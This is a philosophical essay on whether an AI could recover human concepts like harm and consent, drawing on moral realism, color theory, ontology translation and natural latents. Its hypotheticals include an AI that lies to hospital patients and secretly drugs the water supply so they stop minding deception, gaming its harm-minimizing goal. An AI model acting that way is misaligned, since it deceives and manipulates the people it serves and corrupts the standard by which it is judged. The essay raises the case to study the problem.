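4. So if someone from Earth says that only pleasure is good, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that this is false, they aren't contradicting each other. They are using one sound for two different properties, as the two planets do with "water".
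5. But they do seem to be contradicting each other. So Boyd's theory is wrong about moral words.

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think this objection is fatal to any version of naturalist moral realism it applies to. Others distrust the intuition in the last step. Muñoz reports Janice Dowell's view that it has "no probative value". On this view, our hunches about what words mean on Moral Twin Earth aren't good evidence, because we don't speak its language. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions against a different attempt to debunk them.

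Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, suggests that the two speakers could genuinely disagree even if their words refer to different things. For example, they might disagree about how to spend a shared budget. This seems right about some disagreements, but it doesn't show that Boyd's theory is correct, and Geirsson has argued elsewhere that the theory fails for other reasons.

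An AI could be in the same position as the people of Moral Twin Earth. Suppose its developers reward it for using "harm" in ways that human raters approve of, and its use comes to depend on what looks bad to them. On Boyd's theory, its word then refers to what looks bad to raters, so if it calls a well-hidden injury harmless, it is saying something true in its own language. Most of us would say it is wrong about harm, and Putnam's account offers a way to defend that judgment. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he was using it as part of a community that could tell them apart. If the AI likewise uses "harm" as part of our community, it means what we mean and is mistaken about the injury.

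### Can some properties attract words?

A different reply to Horgan and Timmons is that "good" refers to the same property on both planets. It relies on an idea that the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1980s, which philosophers call reference magnetism. Other things being equal, a word refers to the most natural property that fits how people use it. Some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them are genuinely similar. For example, everything people have said about water so far fits H2O, but it also fits the strange property of being H2O until the year 2100 and XYZ afterwards. On Lewis's view, "water" refers to H2O because being H2O is the more natural property.

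Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied this idea to Moral Twin Earth. If one highly natural property roughly fits the way both populations use "good", then both are referring to that property. In that case, the two speakers really do contradict each other, as they seemed to, and at least one population is making moral mistakes.

This works only if some moral property is much more natural than its rivals, and color gives a reason to doubt that. Byrne and Hilbert say their types of reflectance would seem a "motley jumble" to a physicist. If "red" refers to one of these types, it must do so mainly because of how people use the word, not because the type is natural. Magnetism doesn't help with Norma and Norm either, since no candidate for pure green is clearly more natural than the others. If harm is like red, populations with different reactions could still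 be talking about different properties. A moral realist could reply that the relevant kind of naturalness belongs to ethics, not physics. But then an AI with no interest in ethics may not find the property natural at all.

### What an AI has reason to represent

If realism is true, harm and consent still exist when an AI adopts new categories, but the AI may have no reason to represent them. Knowing that a liquid is water helps an AI predict when it will boil and what it will dissolve, so a good model of chemistry will probably have a variable for water. An AI learns little from a surface being red, beyond how it will look to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that colors have few interesting causal powers apart from their effects on perceivers. An AI that only predicts how surfaces absorb light and warm up would do better to record their full reflectance, and would gain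 nothing from grouping red ones together. But an AI that predicts what drivers will do needs to know which lights they see as red.

Harm may be more like water than red in this respect. Boyd thought that human goods such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life form a cluster because they tend to support one another. Harms also tend to cluster. A serious injury can lead to pain, lost income and loneliness, each of which can make the others worse. A single variable for much of what we call harm could therefore help an AI predict how people's lives go, and research on natural latents is about when different models will share such a variable. But that variable could miss a betrayal that the victim never discovers, because the betrayal may have no further effects to predict.

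Consent could be even easier to miss. Suppose two patients have the same operation and recover equally well, but one agreed to it only because the surgeon lied. If no one discovers the lie, an AI that predicts medical outcomes may be just as accurate without distinguishing the two cases.

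## When can a human concept be recovered from an AI's world model?

An AI that predicts medical outcomes may have no reason to distinguish a patient who agreed to surgery from one whose surgeon lied. But to predict well, it would have to keep some other human concepts, at least in a form that someone could translate. Mathematical work on translating between world models partly explains which ones. The earliest method assumes that somebody has written out both models in full.

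### Four cells become five

The translation method that de Blanc called ad hoc applies to models with a finite list of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the hidden state changes, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old ontology and subscript 1 the new one.

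The programmers have written a utility function U that gives a number to every old state. To apply U to new states, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it can treat a new state as, say, half one old state and half another. The utility of a new state is then the weighted average of U over the old states φ assigns to it. This new utility function is written U∘φ.

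De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on what anyone calls the states. If the models are nearly identical, φ should come close to a one-to-one match. So de Blanc added a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse, and chose both maps to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

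KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes that come from another, and is zero if the two are the same. The first term compares two ways of predicting what an action will do in the new model. One is to use the new model directly. The other is to translate the current state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. The second term measures how well the old model, reached through φ, predicts the new model's sensor readings. The last two terms test the old model against the new one in the same way. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

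De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, started from ten random points, found a map that matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The map matches the new second cell with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and it splits the new middle cell almost evenly between those two old cells. Under U∘φ the right end is worth 1 and every other cell is worth 0, so the goal carries over as most people would expect.

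A different goal would have carried over less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would make the new second cell worth 1 and the middle cell worth about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from how well the two models predict each other, not from anyone's decision about what the middle cell should be worth, and the programmers might reject it, just as they might reject a formula's result for carbon-14 diamonds.

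De Blanc admits that the method works only for this class of models and that large ontologies would take too much computation. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actuators, and de Blanc leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. Because the method ignores the names of states, it can also fail to tell opposite states apart. Suppose that both models include a vanished friend who is either happy or unhappy, and that the friend's happiness has no connection to anything the agent can do or observe. Swapping the two possibilities leaves the total unchanged, so the method has two equally good maps, and one of them turns a wish for the friend's happiness into a wish for the friend's unhappiness.

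### What Alice can guarantee about Bob

An advanced AI's world model is unlikely to be in a form people can read. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what one agent, Alice, can guarantee about the model of another agent, Bob, without seeing it. In a toy version from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet, but their models look nothing alike inside. Under what conditions can Alice be sure that Bob's latent variables determine hers?

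The answer uses three conditions. X₁ and X₂ are two observables, such as readings from two places, and Λ is a latent variable.

- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. For example, anyone who knows a die's bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous ones.
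- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. A thermometer gives nearly the same temperature in any part of the gas, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because molecular collisions quickly scramble everything else that one part of the gas could reveal about a distant part. *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on this research program, points out that even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty about where the molecules started, and that collisions would make this uncertainty grow exponentially. After a short time, the superintelligence could predict the gas no better than someone who knew only its energy, volume and number of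 particles.

The first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Suppose Λ has a fixed value but Λ′ could still be 0 or 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so X₁ would sometimes indicate 0 when X₂ indicated 1. But redundancy requires X₁ and X₂ always to indicate the same value, so Λ′ can have only one value once Λ is fixed.

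The second theorem applies when Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both of their latents mediate. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which gives the redundancy that a natural latent requires.

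The first theorem may be the more useful of the two for human values because it only requires the human concept to be redundant, not to be a natural latent. The AI's latent must still explain all the dependence between the observables.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and finds the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, since a nearly fair coin might give mostly heads the first time and mostly tails the second. On average, someone who has seen the second batch still lacks 0.058 bits of information about the first batch's median, where one bit is the information in a fair coin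 flip. The approximate form of the first theorem adds the mediation error, here zero, to twice the redundancy error. So anyone who knows the bias is missing at most about 0.12 bits about the median. (The first batch fixes its own median exactly, so a more careful calculation halves this to 0.058.)

An agent whose model included only the bias would almost always know the median too, even though the median is a crude summary from which nobody could recover the bias.

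### Two patches of one wall

Color resembles Carol's median. Wentworth and Lorell use a bicycle's color as an example of a redundant variable, because any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals it. They don't consider what this implies for an observer with different eyes, but we can work that out by applying the theorem to the three surfaces described earlier, A, B and D. People see A and B as the same color and D as a different one, but a machine that records four bands of light can tell all three apart.

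Suppose someone has painted a wall evenly with one of the three paints, each equally likely, and X₁ and X₂ are four-band readings of two patches of the wall. Human color is a function of the four bands, so either reading alone is enough to work it out. By the first theorem, any latent that fully explains the dependence between the patches determines the wall's human color. This holds for an AI's latent even if the AI has neither human eyes nor a word for red.

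But color isn't a natural latent here, because it doesn't mediate. Someone who knows only that the wall has the color shared by A and B can still learn about the second patch by measuring the first, because if the first is A, the second is too. On average, color leaves about 0.67 of the 1.58 bits of dependence between the patches unexplained. The natural latent is the paint's full reflectance, which determines color but can't be recovered from it.

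This result depends on what the observer can measure. If X₁ and X₂ were the responses of human cones instead of four-band readings, color would explain everything the patches have in common and would be a natural latent. Whether color is natural in this technical sense therefore depends on both the wall and the observer. That is awkward for anyone who hopes natural latents will pick out the properties things have independently of observers.

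There is no guarantee for the two-sum machine, which can't distinguish A from D. Human color isn't a function of the machine's observables, so even a perfect explanation of its readings leaves an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the wall's human color. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) similarly argues that we can expect visiting aliens to arrive at some of our concepts if they look around on Earth with sense organs that pick up some of the same data.

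Even for the four-band machine, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Every function of reflectance is redundant across the patches, including the colors goldfish see and the value of b4 alone, and the machine's latent determines all of them. The theorem doesn't identify which of these functions people call color. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents over which parts of the world.

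*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves a theorem prompted by a related puzzle, which is what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. Roughly, if one latent stays natural over a mixture of two distributions however the proportions change, then it is natural over each distribution separately. The post doesn't explain how the theorem would apply to color, but a commenter suggests applying it to a mixture of red cars and red apples. A latent that works for any proportion of the two can't depend on anything specific to cars or to apples, which leaves redness.

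### Noise and near agreement

Real walls have dirt and uneven paint, and real sensors are noisy. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how much difference a little noise makes. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the same random bit, except that 1% of the time an unrelated random bit replaces Bob's. They still share 0.955 bits of mutual information. But there is no longer any informative variable that each of them can work out with certainty from their own bit, so there is no exact redundancy and no exact natural latent.

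Its sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates how good an approximation can be when two noisy views follow a normal distribution. If a concept has to explain everything the views have in common, each view alone leaves part of the concept undetermined. This remainder approaches half a bit as the views become more alike, and falls to zero only if they are identical. If the concept can leave a little of what the views share unexplained, the best balance for strongly overlapping views has about a fifth of a bit of each kind of error. The post concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept will always differ somewhat from ours, and raises the question of how large the difference is for the concepts we care about.

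This may not matter much for coarse concepts. Two dirty patches of a wall won't show exactly the same shade, but either will usually show whether the wall is red. Most errors will involve borderline shades, just as most of Carol's errors involved nearly fair coins.

A more serious problem arises when the agents' predictions are only nearly the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert one to the other's view. By the usual measure, their predictions therefore differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny next to a million. But Alice's natural latent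 contains the whole million-bit message, while Bob's contains nothing.

Several commenters doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can change how researchers categorize a whole subject, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an ontology. Another argued that Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, and that two AIs with slightly different training data probably wouldn't differ in this way. The post also constructs a latent that does stay similar when the predictions are similar, though it calls its bound on the difference mediocre.

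These replies make the example less alarming, but they don't restore the guarantee. It still doesn't cover the AI people worry about most, one that predicts the world much better than they do and so won't agree with them about the observables. In the discussion under *Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong, a reader hoped that the theorem would at least cover subjects where a superintelligence predicts only slightly better than humans. The reply was that the theorems aren't always robust to approximate agreement, although a different version of the theory is.

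### Can anyone read consent off the evidence?

A commenter in the same discussion notes that if a human concept is redundant and the AI's latent mediates, people could in principle learn the value of their concept from the AI without making the observations themselves. The commenter adds that this is difficult for human values because people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

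Some harms leave several traces, each of which is decent evidence that the harm occurred. A broken leg, for example, shows up on an X-ray, in the patient's limp and in weeks of missed work. An AI that explained why these three occur together would probably have a latent variable from which we could tell whether the person was injured. An undiscovered betrayal may leave no such set of traces, in which case the AI would have no correlation to explain with a latent variable.

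Consent fails in a different way. Redundancy requires each piece of evidence to contain the answer, but sometimes only a comparison of two pieces can show whether a patient consented. Suppose one record shows which operation the surgeon described and another shows which operation the surgeon performed. The patient consented to the operation only if the two match. Neither record alone shows whether the patient was deceived, because a clear description of an appendectomy looks the same whether or not an appendectomy followed.

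The AI can still recover the information about consent if it keeps both records, because it can compare them, just as the four-band machine can add b2 to b3. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the latents the AI uses to explain the records will show whether they match. Bob could use the first record itself as his latent, which is a valid mediator but doesn't show whether the surgeon told the truth. If the AI then kept only that latent, it would lose the information about consent.

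It may be better to look for consent in general than for consent in particular cases. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. Similarly, 500 rolls of a die reveal nearly the same bias as another 500, although one roll reveals very little. Two large collections of human dealings might each reveal the same general pattern of consent: people ask first, explain what they intend, and get angry and sue if they find out that someone lied to them. Any AI that explained why the two collections were alike would then have what it needed to recover the pattern, even if it often couldn't tell whether a particular patient had consented. This seems to me the most promising use of the theory for values. Its weakness is that undiscovered lies don't contribute to the pattern as lies. An AI could satisfy the theorem by learning a general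 category of apparently consensual dealings from both collections.

### A theory tested on gases and dogs

None of the works discussed here works through an example like consent in as much detail as Wentworth and Lorell give to Carol's coin. *A Test Suite for Concepts* makes a similar complaint. It asks for concrete examples worked through with some precision, and objects to vague claims about how the mathematics connects to different kinds of concept.

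The post proposes test cases that start with balls, oranges and an enclosed volume of gas, move on to dogs in general and one dog named Fido, and end with monogamy and consciousness. The follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, explains why latents are a good way to model concepts but still uses balls and dogs as its examples. It also warns that the requirements for a natural latent are stringent, and that language models have mostly observed human text rather than the physical world, so their environment differs from ours.

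Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested harder cases. One worried that chairs may not form a natural category, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Harms may be similar, since a broken leg and a stolen pension share little beyond their effect on somebody's life. Another reader proposed honesty. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but we don't call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. This reader feared that a superintelligence might see its dealings with humans the same way. A third replied that words like "honesty" include a judgment of good or bad. If so, an AI could match every factual feature of our concept and still apply it to different cases.

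The theorems do hold for any variables, so they apply to monogamy as much as to a gas. The hard part is finding observables that satisfy the conditions. For a gas, it is obvious how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and physics explains why temperature mediates between them. Suitable observables for monogamy or consent still have to be found, and they may not exist.

*The Plan* calls natural latents a major foothold, perhaps the only rigorous one so far, but reports that its authors' main focus moved elsewhere in 2025. The problems it lists next include how minds represent the information in a latent and which laws connect one high-level variable to another. A commenter objects that the program overlooks concepts that depend on the architecture of a particular mind, such as love and humor, which may be natural for humans but much less so for an AI. The painted wall supports this objection,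 because color is a natural latent for observers with human cones but only one function among many for an observer that sees four bands.

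## If a quality is a power to affect observers, which observers count?

A machine that records four bands of light can work out which walls people would call red, but it needs facts about human eyes as well as facts about paint. Dispositionalists would expect this, given their schema for colors:

Green = the disposition to cause experiences of kind K in perceivers of kind P under conditions of kind C.

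If harm and consent work like this, an AI could find out what they refer to by studying people, whatever categories it used for everything else. But it would have to study the right people. It might also be able to change people, and then a defender of the theory would have to explain whether what counts as harm changes too.

### What kind of experience?

For color, K is the hardest term to fill in. A non-reductive dispositionalist describes the experience as one of the thing looking green, so green is the disposition to look green. A reductive dispositionalist describes the experience without using "green" or any equivalent. Byrne and Hilbert point out that the reductive version is riskier. Everyone agrees that cucumbers tend to look green, including those who deny that this tendency is the color, but philosophers disagree about whether the experiences that the reductive version needs exist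 at all.

The reductive version works well for stinging nettles. A nettle leaf is painful if it tends to cause pain in the skin of normal people, and we can identify pain without mentioning leaves. Wittgenstein imagined a world in which many surfaces hurt to touch, and thought people there would speak of pain patches as we speak of red patches. Byrne and Hilbert reject this comparison between pain and color. If you feel a sting in your pocket and find only a piece of fluff there, you wouldn't think that the fluff had misleadingly felt painful. But if you seem to see something red in your pocket and nothing red is there, your eyes have misled you. The sting is a sensation in your hand, whereas vision doesn't seem to involve a "red sensation" in addition to the red things we see.

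The philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a substitute in which regions of a person's visual field can have a property called red′ ("red prime"), which is not itself a color. A tomato is red if it tends to produce red′ regions in normal people. Byrne and Hilbert looked for a case in which someone is aware of red′ without being aware of red, and didn't find one. One of Peacocke's examples is what people see when they face the noonday sun with their eyes closed, but what they are aware of is a color, a yellowish red.

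Theories of value divide in the same way. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, contrasts the claim that a thing is good if certain people would approve of it with the claim that it is good if they would judge it to be good. Only the judgment has to be described using the word "good". A theory of harm might similarly use either distress or the judgment that something is harmful. An AI could probably learn to detect distress, but sad films are distressing and mostly harmless, so the theory may have to use the judgment.

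### Is the definition viciously circular?

The claim that red is the disposition to look red is circular. Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, accept that a circular definition can be true and even informative. For example, defining courage as the disposition to act courageously at least tells us that courage is a disposition to behave in some way. But they think the circle is worse for red, and they illustrate the difference with two ways of saying who Sam is. "Sam is the father of Sam's children" doesn't help much but could be true, whereas "Sam is the father of Sam's father" couldn't be true of anyone.

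Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that red is the disposition to look red.
2. Then a fire truck looks red to someone only if it looks disposed to look red.
3. But "look red" at the end of step 2 must itself mean "look disposed to look red". So the truck must look disposed to look disposed to look red.
4. We can make the same substitution forever, and at no stage have we said what makes the truck look red rather than blue.
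5. So if red were this disposition, nobody could see what color anything is.

A dispositionalist might want to stop at step 2 and say only that the truck looks disposed to look red. Boghossian and Velleman answer that this works only if the last "red" stands for a color that isn't a disposition, in which case the theory has left out the color that people see. They conclude that color experience is systematically mistaken.

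Byrne and Hilbert reply that the argument just gives one property longer and longer names. If red is the disposition to look red, it is also the disposition to look disposed to look red. To see the truck as red, a person only has to see it as having that one property. Similarly, anyone who has met Mark Twain has met Samuel Clemens. The regress would be a serious problem if dispositionalists had to say that the truck strikes people as having every disposition in the series, under that description, but they don't.

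The reply seems right, but it only defends a claim about which property red is. As Byrne and Hilbert acknowledge, the circular definition can't explain red to someone who has no idea what it is. An AI without color vision couldn't learn what red is from the definition alone. It could instead start from examples and take "looking red" to be whatever state people are in when they look at ripe tomatoes. Yates defines red′ in much this way.

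Boghossian and Velleman also object that colors don't look like dispositions. When someone switches on a light, it seems to reveal colors that were already there. Byrne, in *Do Colours Look Like Dispositions?*, agrees that we can't see that colors are dispositions, but notes that alcohol is CH3CH2OH even though it doesn't look like it.

Johnston once defended dispositions as the best candidates for colors, but later argued against the related view that our ordinary concept of red is the concept of a disposition. In Yates's summary, we can explain why a tomato is disposed to look red to normal people by saying that it is red. If "red" just meant "disposed to look red to normal people", we would be saying that the tomato has the disposition because it has the disposition, which explains nothing. Even if this argument succeeds, redness could still be the disposition, just as water is H2O although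 "water" doesn't mean "H2O". An AI trying to find out what "red" refers to needs to identify the property, so it could manage without an account of what the word means.

### Different colors for different people

Dispositionalists usually say that the observers who count are normal human perceivers. But people with normal vision disagree about exact shades. Relationalists say a color chip can be pure green for one viewer and not for another, much as Aristotle could be Alexander's teacher without being Cleopatra's. Cohen's *Color Relationalism* applies this even to a single viewer. On this view, a strip that looks greener on a yellowish background and yellower on a greenish one has a different color for that viewer on each background.

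One objection is that people just say "red" and don't mention perceivers. Cohen replies that they also say a car is moving at 60 miles per hour without adding "relative to the road". The context makes clear which perceivers and circumstances they mean. On this view, people can still be wrong about color. Someone in a parking lot with sodium lamps may see a car as gray, and it really is gray for them under those lamps. But if they call the car gray without realizing that the lighting is unusual, they are wrong, because their claim is about ordinary lighting.

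Some critics object that people seem to disagree in what they see as well as in what they say, which is hard to explain if each sees a different property. Cohen thinks the theory only needs to explain the disagreement in thought and speech. Byrne and Hilbert argue in *Color Relationalism and Relativism* (2017) that the theory's problems can't be overcome.

A relationalist about harm would say that the same lie can be harmful for one population and harmless for another. On this view, an AI could find out which of these properties its users have in mind, but not which one is really harm. Cohen says the perceivers who matter in a conversation have no special standing beyond it, so the AI's users would have to decide whose responses to put into its goal.

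### Values that deserve a response

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1989) argues that values are roughly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He points out that this leaves us to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Yates, one attraction of the theory is that it helps to explain why judgments that something is good tend to motivate people. Lewis makes desire part of the response, so these judgments are beliefs about what we would want.

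A theory like this also deals well with a betrayal that nobody discovers. The betrayal may leave no pattern in the evidence for an AI to explain, but the victim would mind if they knew about it. That disposition exists even if it never shows, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. So an AI that knew what had happened and had a good model of the victim could work out that the betrayal was a harm.

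John McDowell had already compared values to colors in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985). He used a definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, on which a thing has a secondary quality because it is disposed to present a certain perceptual appearance. But he insisted that while red things cause a response, the responses relevant to value are "not merely elicited but merited", as he put it in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006).

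For a dispositionalist, the main difference between value and color is that we can ask whether people are right to respond to something as good or bad. If a tomato looks red to normal people in good light, a dispositionalist thinks that settles whether it is red. But suppose a marriage between people of different castes disgusts everyone in a town, even after they learn everything there is to know about the couple. Disgust is then the normal, informed response there. We can still ask whether the marriage gives the townspeople any reason to be disgusted, and most of us would say it doesn't. More facts about how they respond wouldn't settle whether they are right to respond that way.

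McDowell adds that our view of what is valuable is "a work in progress", so a good theory shouldn't imply that people already have everything right.

### People as they are, or as they might become

Suppose surgeons operate on everyone so that red things look green and green things look red. Would tomatoes still be red? On the plain reading, "normal observers" means whoever is normal in the situation described. After the operation, those are the altered people, so tomatoes become green even though nothing has happened to them. Many philosophers dislike this result and rigidify the account, so that "normal observers" means those who are actually normal now. Tomatoes then stay red and merely look green. Yates doesn't share the intuition that they would stay red, but is less sure about similar cases in morality.

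In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) calls the plain reading "flexible" and offers a test for which reading a word needs. If everyone's sense of humor changed so much that *The Simpsons* amused nobody, would the show still be funny? López de Sa thinks most people would say no, so "funny" is flexible, and so are "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable". López de Sa argues that moral words are flexible too, but admits that the argument relies on intuitions that many people say they don't have. Simon Blackburn has the opposite intuition, and says that if everyone came to think it was fine to mistreat animals, people would have become worse and mistreating animals still wouldn't be fine.

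In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, also from 2006, López de Sa used the distinction to pose a dilemma for McDowell. McDowell had compared values to colors to answer J. L. Mackie, who thought objective values would be too strange to exist, partly because of how they would have to motivate people. On the flexible reading, good things appeal to people however people change, which gives McDowell an answer to Mackie. But value then changes whenever people do, which threatens realism. On the rigid reading, value stays the same, but people who had changed might not care about it, so the link between value and motivation isn't guaranteed and McDowell has no answer to Mackie.

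McDowell chooses the rigid reading and thinks it still answers Mackie. Mackie was attacking the idea that a value would motivate anyone who recognized it, not that it would motivate everyone. People "as we are" have the capacities needed to recognize values. If we imagine people who have lost those capacities, their indifference doesn't count against the link between recognizing a value and being motivated by it. Similarly, the fact that human eyes might not have been sensitive to wavelength doesn't make colors unreal.

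This answer is consistent, but it gives no way to tell whether people have lost the ability to recognize a value or have stopped making a mistake.

### Wright's test

Crispin Wright's work on color and shape shows why it is hard to tell whether people's judgments make things red or only detect that they are. In good conditions, normal people judge a thing to be red if and only if it is red, but they do about equally well with squares, so the match doesn't settle the question. Socrates raises the same question about piety in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether acts are pious because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are pious.

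Wright states that if conditions are optimal, a thing is red if and only if a suitable person judges it to be red. He puts the "if" clause first because of cases like a red chameleon that sits on a green carpet in the dark and turns green when someone turns on a light to look at it. A simpler formula, on which a thing is red if and only if people would judge it red in good light, would wrongly imply that the chameleon wasn't red in the dark. Wright's version avoids this error because it applies only once the light is on.

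According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright thinks that judgments settle what a concept applies to only if the formula meets four conditions:

- A priority: anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true just by thinking about it.
- Substantiality: we can describe the optimal conditions without saying "whatever it takes to get the answer right".
- Independence: the description doesn't assume any facts about which things have the quality.
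- Extremal condition: nothing explains the other three conditions better than the fact that judgments settle the matter. For example, people's judgments about their own pain meet the other conditions, but only because people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain.

Red meets the conditions, since we can describe good viewing conditions without assuming anything about the color of things: outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day, with an attentive observer who has normal eyes. Square fails the a priority condition because measuring a thing's sides and angles can overrule how it looks, and we know only from experience that looking and measuring tend to agree.

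Wright's moral example is the judgment that someone's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would know the speaker's motives and what the speaker could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and pay full attention. The judge would also have to be morally suitable, since a callous person could meet all the other requirements and still get it wrong. But we can't say who is morally suitable without relying on moral facts, so the formula fails the independence condition. It also fails substantiality, because "morally suitable" comes close to meaning "able to get the answer right".

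McDowell's account faces much the same problem. If we tell an AI to find out what harm is by consulting well-informed and attentive people, it may consult people who have become callous. If we add that the people consulted must respond as the facts merit, the AI needs to know something about harm before it can choose them.

### An AI makes people stop minding lies

Suppose an AI runs a hospital and aims to minimize harm to its patients. It often lies to them about their treatment to save time. Each lie counts as a harm, since the patient would object on finding out. The AI then puts a drug in the water supply. The drug has no effect on memory, intelligence or the capacity for pleasure, but it stops people from minding deception. Patients now don't object even when they learn exactly how the AI lied to them.

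On the plain reading, lies stop being harmful once the drug takes effect, so the AI has reduced harm without telling fewer lies. It understands "harm" in this sense and may care about reducing it more than anything else. People would have objected to the drug beforehand, so the AI might have to count giving it to them as a harm. But that is one harm per person, compared with the harms from a lifetime of lies, so the drug could still reduce harm overall.

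On the rigidified reading, the lies are as harmful as ever, because people as they are now would object to them. The drug doesn't reduce harm, so the AI has no reason to use it. But this reading also makes people's present mistakes permanent. Ideal conditions would correct mistakes that come from ignorance, such as the belief that leaded gasoline was harmless, but not bad responses to known facts. Many people in the past knew exactly what happened when teachers beat schoolchildren and saw no harm in it. If they had permanently tied "harm" to their own responses, beatings would still not count as harmful in their sense, even after people came to object, just as a change in people's eyes would not change the colors of things.

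Peter Railton has a related reason for not rigidifying "good". In Yates's version of the example, people in the future reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed is a clone of Ethan, though neither knows it, and they share a taxi with Bill. Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. But if present-day responses determine what is good, it may be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, and people in the future can no longer see the value of kinship. Railton thinks "good" is more like "bitter", since the same thing can be bitter to one person and sweet to another. This is plausible for kinship, but in the hospital example it would mean that lies are harmful for us but not for the patients who took the drug, which is the result that rigidifying was supposed to prevent.

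Rigidifying also offers less protection than it seems to. After taking the drug, people will still use the word "harm", and they may tie it to their own responses as we tied it to ours. If they do, their word will refer to a different property, so they won't be contradicting us when they call the hospital's lies harmless. Sean Holland uses a version of Moral Twin Earth to make this kind of objection to rigidified theories of value. The practical danger is that if the AI always uses "harm" as its current users do, it can change what the word refers to by changing the users.

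According to Yates, Mark LeBar replies to Holland by asking whether the difference in temperament between the two populations justifies their different judgments. If it doesn't, we needn't worry that the other population judges differently. If it does, it would be chauvinistic to insist on our own responses. This brings us back to the question of what merits a response.

On the merits reading, the question is whether the patients' new indifference is warranted, and in many cases it doesn't seem to be. A patient who is lied to about the risks of an operation can't make an informed choice about having it, with or without the drug, and that is a loss even if the patient doesn't mind. Indifference to other lies could be an improvement. Perhaps it was always a little silly to feel wronged when a nurse falsely complimented a haircut. The merits reading can therefore condemn most of the hospital's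 lies while allowing that people were once too sensitive about some of them. McDowell also holds that someone can be wrong about a value through no fault of their own, which seems to describe these patients.

The disadvantage is that no survey can settle whether the lies are harmful. Nearly everyone says they are before the drug, and nearly everyone says they aren't afterward, so the AI has to find another way to work out which group is right.

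### Repainting a bad deed

An AI could also leave people unchanged and alter what they observe. In a short poem in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram uses this kind of change to object to treating values like colors. A coat of green paint makes a red thing green without changing anyone's eyes. So if values were like colors, someone with a sufficiently advanced paintbrush could turn evil deeds into good ones.

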